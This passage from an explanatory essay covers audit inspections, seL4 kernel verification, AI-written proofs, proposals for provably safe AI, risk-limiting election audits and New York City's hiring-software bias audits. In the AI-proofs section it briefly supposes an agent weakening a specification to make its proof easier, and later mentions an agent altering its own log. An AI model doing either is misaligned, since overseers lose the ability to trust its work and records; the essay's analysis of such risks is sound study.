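The Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% came while the PCAOB was under political attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and required it to cut staff. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9.4% smaller than the previous one. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed disciplinary actions over audits in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterward. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) found that total penalties from the PCAOB and the SEC fell 66% in 2025.

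*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an analysis on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, gives reasons to doubt that the audits improved so much. It puts the odds of a fall this large occurring by chance at one in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It also notes that the PCAOB dated the four firms' reports on a single day in 2025 but over nine weeks in 2026, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The analysis presents this as speculation, and the law keeps such negotiations secret.

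Figures from other countries give the sceptics some support. CPAB (2026), the Canadian regulator, found significant problems in 23% of the audits it inspected in 2025, almost unchanged from 24% in 2024. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The American figures have also changed abruptly before. The Big Four rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Audits are very unlikely to have become twice as bad in two years, so changes in how strict the inspectors are probably explain some of the movement in both directions.

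However, favouritism towards the largest firms would not explain why the rate fell even further at smaller American firms with more than 100 clients, nor would general leniency easily explain why it rose at the non-US members of the global networks. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman since February 2026, says the board is still trying to identify the causes. The published rates cannot show whether audits really improved, because more lenient inspections would also lower them. An outside team could find out by re-inspecting a sample of the same audit files from both years under a single standard.

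Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. This could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. But inspectors who rely on a firm's assessment may overlook risky clients that the firm has missed, so it would be sensible to keep choosing some audits at random.

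### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It suits pollution audits, since many firms can measure what comes out of a chimney. A large bank's auditor needs specialised knowledge and may take a year or more to learn its books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits. There would also be few auditors to choose from, because the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value, and a bank may already employ one or two of the four as consultants. Making companies change auditors at fixed intervals is a milder measure, but each new auditor still has to learn the company's books. In a GAO survey in 2003, most large audit firms expected the first year with a new client to cost over 20% more than later years.

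A public pool removes the auditee's power over the fee, but someone else then has to set it. If the fee is too low, auditors will do poor work or refuse the job. Duflo and colleagues had to pay nearly twice the going rate in Gujarat. England has something close to a pool for local government, where a central body appoints the auditors of almost all councils and sets their fees. Only five of 467 audits of the 2022–23 accounts were finished by the deadline. Low fees were one cause, along with a shortage of auditors and more demanding rules. Whoever controls the pool can also cut it, as the PCAOB's recent history illustrates.

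Insurers have a more direct interest in the truth, because they pay if the auditor misses something. Companies that insure steam boilers have used their own inspectors since the nineteenth century. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed in 2002 that companies insure their shareholders against false accounts, with the insurer choosing and paying the auditor. The company would publish the premium, so investors could treat a high one as a warning. The premiums would be an added expense, though, and because an insurer covers losses only up to the policy's limit, it would have little reason to pay for finding a fault whose damage went far beyond that limit or fell on people the policy did not cover.

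Governments could also do more of the checking themselves. The Gujarat researchers tested this separately and described it as costly in their grant summary on Grantome, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

Re-measurement would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy for company accounts. Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is cheap, and violations were so common that even a small sample contained many. Re-auditing a company costs about as much as the original audit, and serious misstatements are much rarer. If 2% of companies with clean opinions had materially false accounts, a regulator would have to re-audit about 150 of them at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the second auditors might miss it too.

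## The seL4 kernel: software proved to match its specification

Inspectors who sample audits and engineers who test programs examine only a small share of the cases that could go wrong. For some software, engineers can instead prove mathematically that the program meets its specification in every case. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, verified this way in 2009.

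### What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification begins with a specification written in logic. Suppose a routine is meant to sort lists of numbers. Testing cannot cover every case, because even a list of ten 32-bit numbers has about 10^96 possible values. A proof instead uses the structure of the program. If the routine inserts each number in turn among those already sorted, the engineer proves that a list of one number is in order and that each insertion keeps the list in order. The routine therefore works for lists of any length. A condition that every step preserves, such as "the list so far is in order", is called an invariant.

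Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant like Isabelle or Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. The checker could be faulty, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

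A much bigger danger is a specification that leaves something out. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If it also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program could still satisfy it by returning 1, 2, 3 and so on. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as before. Without this condition, a proof that a useless program meets the specification would be valid. This is a failure of validation, and no proof checker can detect it.

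### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides memory and processor time among programs and keeps them from interfering with one another. Because it has unrestricted access to the hardware, a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only this work and leaves jobs such as running the printer to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of lower-level assembly code.

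The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel should do, an executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step that the abstract specification allows, a property called functional correctness. It holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious. It also implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

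The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Most of the difficulty was in showing that no part of the kernel broke any of its more than 150 invariants. Changes also took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about another person-year to verify.

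Student projects and an adaptation of the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification revealed another 144, so ordinary use had found only a tenth of the known defects. A determined testing campaign would probably have found more. Many of the 144 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, and many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one place, the code checked for the wrong value to determine whether a device needed attention.

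The earlier stage of the proof, which compared the two specifications, led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these related to bugs in the algorithms or design. So the proof also exposed some faults in the specification, but only where the specification conflicted with something else the team had written down.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that the specification enforces security. If system designers set the permissions correctly, a program cannot alter data without authority or learn another program's secrets. These proofs bring the specification closer to what users want, because people can judge a property like "no program can read another's secrets" much more easily than thousands of lines of logic. By then the proofs and specifications had grown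 to 480,000 lines.

### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues listed their assumptions in 2009, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list:

| Assumption | Position now |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly into machine code | No longer needed on some processors, where automatic tools check the machine code itself |
| The assembly code is correct | Still assumed, after careful human review |
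| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into a correct initial state | Still assumed |
| The hardware works as described, including its memory caches | Still assumed |
| Devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel | Still assumed, unless engineers verify the software that controls them |
| Programs cannot learn secrets by measuring how long operations take | Outside the proof of confidentiality |
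| The specification describes what users need | Partly supported by the security proofs, otherwise a matter of judgement |

The Foundation reports in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use. In that time, seL4's developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation promotes seL4 and benefits from a good record, but its admission about the unverified code makes the claim more believable. It also cites independent tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test it and found no errors in its middle stages of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

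The proof would almost certainly reveal any place where the C code departs from the specification, but it cannot detect an overheating chip.

### Where proved software still fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through testing and code review, in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to coordinate. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned incorrect results. Eleven of the 16 were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved program to the operating system and network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

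Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Faria (2017) stresses this finding in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The known bugs they examined in unproved distributed systems did include protocol faults. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in other ways, and it cannot show how many bugs the proofs prevented. But it suggests that the proofs worked where they applied, and that testers should concentrate on the boundary between proved and unproved code.

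The same pattern appeared in 2026 with lean-zip, a compression program that comes with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that compiled Lean programs depend on, and a way to crash an archive reader that was also unverified. The theorem also has a gap like the one in the sorting example, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

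The proved description can also differ from the program people run. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype for proving which AI model produced a reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the three agree. People have to compare the Lean statements with the other versions by hand.

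### AI-written proofs

Writing proofs by hand costs far too much for most software, but AI is changing this quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still presented a theorem from seL4 that language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

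By September, two researchers had used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small kernel for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) puts the development cost at less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. That is far less than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but it excludes the researchers' own time, and they could use methods that did not exist in 2009. They wrote 6,058 prompts, about one for every 83 actions the agents took with their tools. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and proved, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

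Anthropic and the verification company Theorem have applied the method to 123 open-source libraries, having Claude turn existing tests into specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"). The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including one that took an input of nearly 64 megabytes to trigger, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it. However, the proofs cover only particular properties of programs running in a simplified model of Linux.

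In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about the code that encrypts messages in Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AI agents took four weeks to do work that would once have taken experts years. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into the code, and each time the system proved that the code was insecure. This is the right kind of test, but two known bugs are too few to show how well the specifications would handle an unfamiliar one. A method that caught only half of such bugs would still catch both a quarter of the time.

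### Why the human work moves to the specification

The Signal proof contains about 6.5 million lines, which no person needs to read because Lean checks them. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the machine behaves. That is three times the length of seL4's C code. The DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", they wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Their proof would not reveal code elsewhere in the app that copied messages before encryption, because no specification covered the rest of the app.

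An Anthropic experiment gives a rough measure of how much a specification helps in finding bugs. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in older versions of four programs, partly by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. When they told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey, this method found all 21. When the model had to infer the rule from the code, it found eight, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The gap is large, but it probably exaggerates the benefit, because being told exactly which rule the code breaks is a strong hint about where to look. Some models also remembered many of the older bugs from their training.

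Cryptography is well suited to verification because published standards already state in detail what each algorithm must do, whereas most programs have no such standard. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a method in which people or AI agents translate the standard into Lean, people compare the translation with the original, and agents write the proofs.

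AI can draft specifications too. The system in *SpecAgent* (2026) drafted them at an average cost of about 62 cents, whereas verifying one security program by hand had taken five months. But a specification drafted from existing code may record the code's mistakes as intended behaviour. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof could also weaken the specification to make the proof easier. Someone still has to decide whether the specification is the right one, and that decision matters more when proofs are cheap.

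### Proposals for provably safe AI

A program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only that its output be in order. Similarly, an AI system that refuses every request meets one that requires only that it do no direct harm. To rule out such a system, developers would add that it must be helpful. They would then have to define help and harm in logic, and specify how much risk to one person is acceptable for the benefit of another. No agreed formal statement of these aims exists, and people who disagree about ethics would not accept the same one.

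Some researchers think that proof can nevertheless make advanced AI safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their central idea is that people need not understand a powerful AI system if the system must supply a proof with everything it builds, because a simple program can check the proof.

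Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. For an AI that runs a power grid, the model could describe how current flows, and the specification could forbid any line from carrying more than its rated load. If the verifier could not approve a command, a simpler controller would take over. The verifier may guarantee only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

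Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply to models and not to the world. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond present science, and measurements of the bodies it might enter. Dickson also doubted that AI would help enough with these problems in time. AI has since made proofs about software much easier to produce, but code has exact rules that engineers can write down, unlike a body or a society.

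Supporters can reply that a model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that testing also depends on assumptions about the world. This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers know most of the ways a line can overload. It is much weaker for an AI system that talks to people and writes software, because even a cautious model has to include the route by which harm occurs. If nobody thought of that route, the proof cannot reveal it. The Nimrod's engineers likewise could not assess the path from the relief valve, because they had missed it.

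Proof is more promising for the ordinary software that confines an AI system. An engineer could run an AI agent on seL4 and prove, given the assumptions in the table, that it cannot alter files outside its permissions. But nobody yet knows how to define honesty in a form that would let a proof checker verify that the emails the agent is permitted to send are honest.

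## Election audits that do not rely on the voting software

A proof like seL4's would be one way to make voting machines trustworthy. It would have to cover the touch screens, the scanners and the programs that add up the totals, and someone would still have to show that the machines in polling places were running the proved software. Election officials can avoid most of this work if voters record their choices on paper, because officials can then find out who won from the ballots, whatever the software did.

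### Software independence

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and John Wack, who worked at the American standards institute NIST, named this idea in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). In a software-independent voting system, even an unnoticed bug or secret change in the software cannot alter the result without leaving signs that people could find. Voluntary federal guidelines for voting machines now require new systems to have this property, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

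One way to test a voting system is to ask what an adversary could do by secretly replacing all its software. On a paperless touch-screen machine, the adversary could record a vote for Jones whenever someone chose Smith. Nobody could tell afterwards, because the software wrote the only record. If voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, the adversary can still make the scanner report the wrong winner, but the ballots will still show how people voted.

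Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, summed up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He found the alternatives weak. Officials can cast test votes on a few machines on election day, but someone could signal to malicious code that it is being tested. They can also try to confirm that each machine runs the certified program, but this would not reveal an error in the program itself. Rivest thought anyone certifying a software-dependent system should demand a formal proof of correctness and public source code.

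The definition requires only that people could detect an error. A system with paper ballots satisfies it even if officials lock the ballots away and never look at them, but unread ballots give the public no assurance. Someone has to read them, and reading all of them after every election would be expensive.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of paper ballots with a known maximum chance, called the risk limit or alpha, of letting a wrong outcome stand. The outcome means who won, since exact totals are practically impossible to get right. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes one of the simplest methods, called ballot polling because auditors draw ballots at random and read them, much as a pollster questions a random sample of voters.

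Officials begin with a manifest, a list of every container of ballots and the number in each. They must compile it without relying on the voting system, as the Carter Center, a non-profit that observes elections, stressed after Georgia's 2022 audit. Otherwise a fault that left a box out of the count could also leave it off the list, and the auditors would never draw a ballot from it. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a long random number, and a published program uses that number to calculate which ballots to draw. This prevents anyone from knowing the selection in advance and lets the public check it by repeating the calculation.

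Suppose there are two candidates, and s is the winner's reported share of the vote. The auditors proceed as follows:

1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the number by 2s if the ballot is for the reported winner, or by 2(1 − s) if it is for the loser.
3. If the number has reached 1/alpha, stop and accept the outcome.
4. Otherwise, draw another ballot. The auditors may give up sampling at any point and count every ballot by hand, in which case the full count decides who won.

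If the machines report 60% for Smith and the risk limit is 5%, the auditors need to reach 20. Each ballot for Smith multiplies the number by 1.2 and each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 0.8. The first six draws might go like this:

| Draw | Vote | Multiply by | Running number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Smith | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | Jones | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 4 | Smith | 1.2 | 1.38 |
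| 5 | Jones | 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 6 | Smith | 1.2 | 1.33 |

Six ballots are weak evidence. Even if every ballot drawn were for Smith, it would take 17 for the number to reach 20. If the sample matches the reported shares, the number reaches 20.5 after 150 ballots, 90 of them for Smith. But if the first 100 ballots split evenly, the number will be about 0.13, and the auditors will probably have to do a full hand count.

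### Why a wrong outcome rarely escapes

If Smith did not win, at most half of the ballots are for Smith. A tie is the hardest of these cases to catch. In a tie, each draw is equally likely to multiply the running number by 1.2 or by 0.8, so the average factor is 1. The same is true for any reported share s, because 2s and 2(1 − s) average 1. The running number therefore has an expected value of 1 however many ballots the auditors draw.

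Now suppose the auditors freeze the number as soon as it reaches 20. Its average over all possible audits is still 1, and it can never be negative. If more than one audit in 20 reached 20, those audits alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of accepting the wrong winner is therefore at most 5%. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) gives a formal version of this proof and compares such numbers to the money of a gambler who starts with one unit. If the game is fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units.

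If Smith clearly lost, the audit is even less likely to accept Smith as the winner. With a reported share of 60% and a true share of 45%, the chance is at most one in 400. The audit's detection power is at least 95% against any miscount that changes the winner, whether a bug, a hacker or a badly configured scanner caused it. Election auditors know this minimum before they draw a ballot, whereas researchers in Gujarat had to re-measure the pollution to learn how much the auditors missed.

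As with any clean report, the chance that an accepted outcome is wrong also depends on how common wrong outcomes were before the audit. If one in 100 reported outcomes were wrong, audits with a 5% risk limit would leave about one wrong outcome in every 2,000 accepted.

### How many ballots the auditors need

The expected number of ballots for a BRAVO audit with a 5% risk limit, if the reported shares are correct, rises steeply as the race gets closer:

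| Winner's reported share | Expected number of ballots |
|---|---|
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 608 |
| 52% | 3,768 |
| 51% | 15,027 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots to check. These figures don't depend on the size of the electorate, so 153 ballots are enough for a city or a large state. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

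Any single audit may take much longer than the average. In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) calculated that when the winner's reported share is 55% and the risk limit is a looser 10%, half of audits finish within 332 ballots, but one in ten needs more than 974. Auditors also draw ballots in large rounds, because fetching them one at a time is impractical. Applying BRAVO's rule only at the end of a round wastes information, and the ATHENA method roughly halves the size of the first round. Neither method helps much when the result is very close. For New Hampshire's 2016 presidential vote, a BRAVO round with a 90% chance of finishing the audit would have needed more ballots than voters had cast.

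BRAVO can also lead to unnecessary counting when the machines report the right winner but the wrong shares. If they report 60% for Smith and the true share is 52%, most audits will end in a full hand count that confirms Smith's victory. This error doesn't raise the risk of accepting the wrong winner. Stark's ALPHA method reduces the extra counting by adjusting to the ballots already drawn.

Comparison audits usually need fewer ballots than ballot polling, but they require more from the voting system. In Colorado, auditors compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of the same ballots. In Georgia and Pennsylvania, they hand-count randomly chosen batches and compare the totals with the machine's.

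### Colorado and the spread of the method

Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. Since then it has never found a discrepancy caused by equipment not working as designed, according to the state's announcement of the November 2026 results, reported in The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). This is good evidence for the contests the state audited, because the audits had a high chance of exposing a wrong winner.

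An audit of one race is weaker evidence about the other races. Critics in Colorado want the state to audit its closest races. Gonzalez (2026), an election official, replies in *Colorado's election audits are built on math, not politics* that the risk limit is the same whichever race the state picks, and that each sampled ballot contains every contest. She is right about the audited race, but a sample large enough to confirm a landslide provides little evidence about a close race on the same ballot.

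MIT Election Lab reports that seven states required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026 and 36 required traditional ones. A traditional audit usually covers a fixed share of ballots or precincts, so it may check more ballots than necessary after a landslide and too few in a close race. In 2026, Wyoming had its counties hand-count 5% of ballots in certain races. All 23 counties confirmed the machine totals, and Campbell County attributed its ten discrepancies to mistakes by the people counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). The count cost about $500 or less in each of the four counties that gave figures.

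Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, under laws passed in 2021. It chose the Senate race, which Democrat James Talarico had won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). With that margin, a BRAVO audit at a 5% risk limit would need to check a little over 400 ballots on average.

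### Georgia's hand count in 2020

Joe Biden led Donald Trump by only 0.3% in Georgia's machine count, and officials decided that counting all of the roughly five million ballots by hand would be easier than sampling. Teams in 159 counties finished in nine days. They counted 2,475,141 votes for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump, which changed the margin by about 0.01% of the vote. *Risk-Limiting Audit Report Georgia Presidential Contest, November 2020* (2020), by VotingWorks, the non-profit company that supplied the audit software, concluded that the count confirmed Biden's victory.

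The hand count also revealed votes missing from four counties' original results, including 2,755 on a memory card that Fayette County had failed to upload, Good Morning America reported.

Philip Stark, the Berkeley statistician who helped develop BRAVO, denies that the audit limited any risk. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* (2024), he stresses that he has no evidence the outcome was wrong, but he thinks the records are too poor to establish that it was right. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, he found at least 11 tally sheets missing from the audit's totals. They contained more than 3,900 votes, in a state that Biden won by fewer than 12,000 on the count Stark uses. In one precinct, the hand count found 243 election-day votes for Trump, while the first machine count found 193 and the machine recount 162, and nobody has explained the difference.

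The missing sheets would have added 706 votes to Biden's lead, so they are no reason to think that Trump won. But they show that the audit had no reliable way to check whether the count was complete, because Georgia had no trustworthy inventory of ballots to compare it with. Stark may go too far in treating the counts as no evidence, since one hand count and two machine counts all put Biden ahead. But all three relied on the same paper ballots, so a fault in the ballots would cause errors in every count.

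### When the paper is wrong

A risk-limiting audit checks the count against the ballots, so its guarantee covers only the ballots the auditors can find, in their current state. If someone has removed a box or altered its contents, even a perfect audit may confirm the wrong winner. Officials therefore have to compare the number of ballots with the number of voters and keep a record of everyone who handles the ballots. These simpler checks can catch large errors on their own. In November 2026, they led officials in Latah County, Idaho, to discover that 2,342 early votes, about 13% of the county's ballots, were missing from the published results.

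Georgia's procedures still had gaps in 2024, although the Carter Center's observers found that year's audit generally credible. Their report, *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025), describes how Fulton County divided very large batches among its counting teams without recording which ballots each team received. Fulton also made teams recount until their total matched the machine's exactly, which the method does not require. This wastes time and weakens the check, because people who know the expected total may stop looking for errors once they reach it.

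Auditors face a harder problem when a machine marks the ballot. In Georgia, in-person voters make their choices on a touch-screen machine, which prints them in words along with a QR code, and a scanner counts the code. Auditors who count the printed words can catch a scanner that misreads the codes, but they cannot tell whether the touch-screen machine printed what the voter chose. Only the voter knows that, and auditors cannot ask because a secret ballot can't be traced to the person who cast it.

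Rivest counted such machines as software-independent because he assumed that enough voters would check the printout. Stark cites studies finding that voters rarely check and seldom notice errors when they do. Suppose a faulty machine changed 10,000 votes and 5% of the affected voters noticed. Officials would get 500 complaints, which they might dismiss as voters' own mistakes, and 9,500 wrong ballots would go into the box. Even if officials believed the complaints, a hand count of those ballots would repeat the error. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can correct such an error without rerunning the election. Ballots that voters mark by hand come much closer to this standard.

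Georgia is replacing its system, but mainly because it counts votes from QR codes. A 2024 law banned this after 1 July 2026, and legislators later extended the deadline to January 2027. After the November 2026 election, a contractor checked images of all 4.2 million ballots and found discrepancies in 204, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). The check covered all 1,155 contests, far more than a hand audit could. However, it relied on scanned images, and software that can miscount a ballot might also alter its image.

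### Losers who do not accept the result

Georgia's hand count did not end the political dispute over the 2020 election. Trump later asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes. Stark complains that Raffensperger used the audit to portray computer-security experts who criticised the voting machines as conspiracy theorists. An official who overstates what an audit shows can give the public false assurance and make legitimate criticism easier to dismiss.

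An audit that finds no errors may not persuade someone who objects to something other than the count. In July 2026, auditors in Boulder County, Colorado, checked 289 ballots from the primary and found no discrepancies. The Republican member of the board that certifies results still refused to sign. According to Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026), he said his reasons had more to do with statewide election policies and the secretary of state. In Texas, the election lawyer Cris Feldman worried less about an audit's result than about whether officials would respect it.

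Public access lets doubters check an audit only if they attend. At Georgia's 2024 audit, the Carter Center saw only one party observer in Fulton County, from the Libertarian Party. The Center's observers thought that the audit's lapses in ballot handling might leave the public unconvinced if they recurred in a more contentious election.

### What makes the guarantee possible

The guarantee depends on a claim that is either true or false, such as "Smith got more votes than Jones." The closest case in which that claim is false is a tie, so statisticians can calculate the highest chance that the auditors will miss a wrong result. Nobody can do the same calculation for an aircraft, because nobody can identify the mildest way in which it might be unsafe.

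It also depends on records that the software did not create. Gonzalez points out that companies need outside auditors because they write their own records, whereas voters create the ballots. This is a real advantage, though officials store and transport the ballots afterwards, which is why the handling records matter. (The same issue arises with AI agents when an agent can write or alter its own log.)

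Finally, officials can resolve any doubt by counting every ballot. Georgia's full count took thousands of hours of work, but it was possible, whereas no one can fly an airliner for a billion hours to settle a dispute about its design. Without the option of a full count, auditors who drew a worrying sample could tell the public only that the result was in doubt, not who had won.

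## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first government to enforce a law requiring independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The auditors mostly depend on records kept by employers or their software suppliers, whereas election auditors examine ballots that voters marked. Employers also decide whether the law applies to them.

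### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to give candidates a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered, even though a competitor using the same software may be.

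A covered employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or supplier. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualities the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

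An employer can meet all these duties and keep using a tool that its own audit shows to be heavily biased. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law instead relies on publicity, in the hope that applicants will avoid biased employers and employers will demand fairer software.

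### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

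American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the city does not suggest that the employer should stop using it.

With complete data, the ratio detects large differences fairly well. Suppose a tool tends to select 50% of men and 35% of women, a true ratio of 0.7, and the auditor has records of 100 applicants of each sex. The measured ratio will fall below 0.8 nearly four times in five. But it will also fall below 0.8 about one time in nine if the tool tends to select half of each group, so a low ratio in a small sample justifies looking further but doesn't prove bias.

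The measure is weaker for tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever score an applicant really needs. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews only the 20 with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
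| Scored high enough for an interview | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The required audit would report perfect equality. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing groups at every point in the range of scores.

Impact ratios also do not measure whether a tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would have ratios close to 1. A tool with a low ratio may still be lawful if the employer can show that it measures something the job requires.

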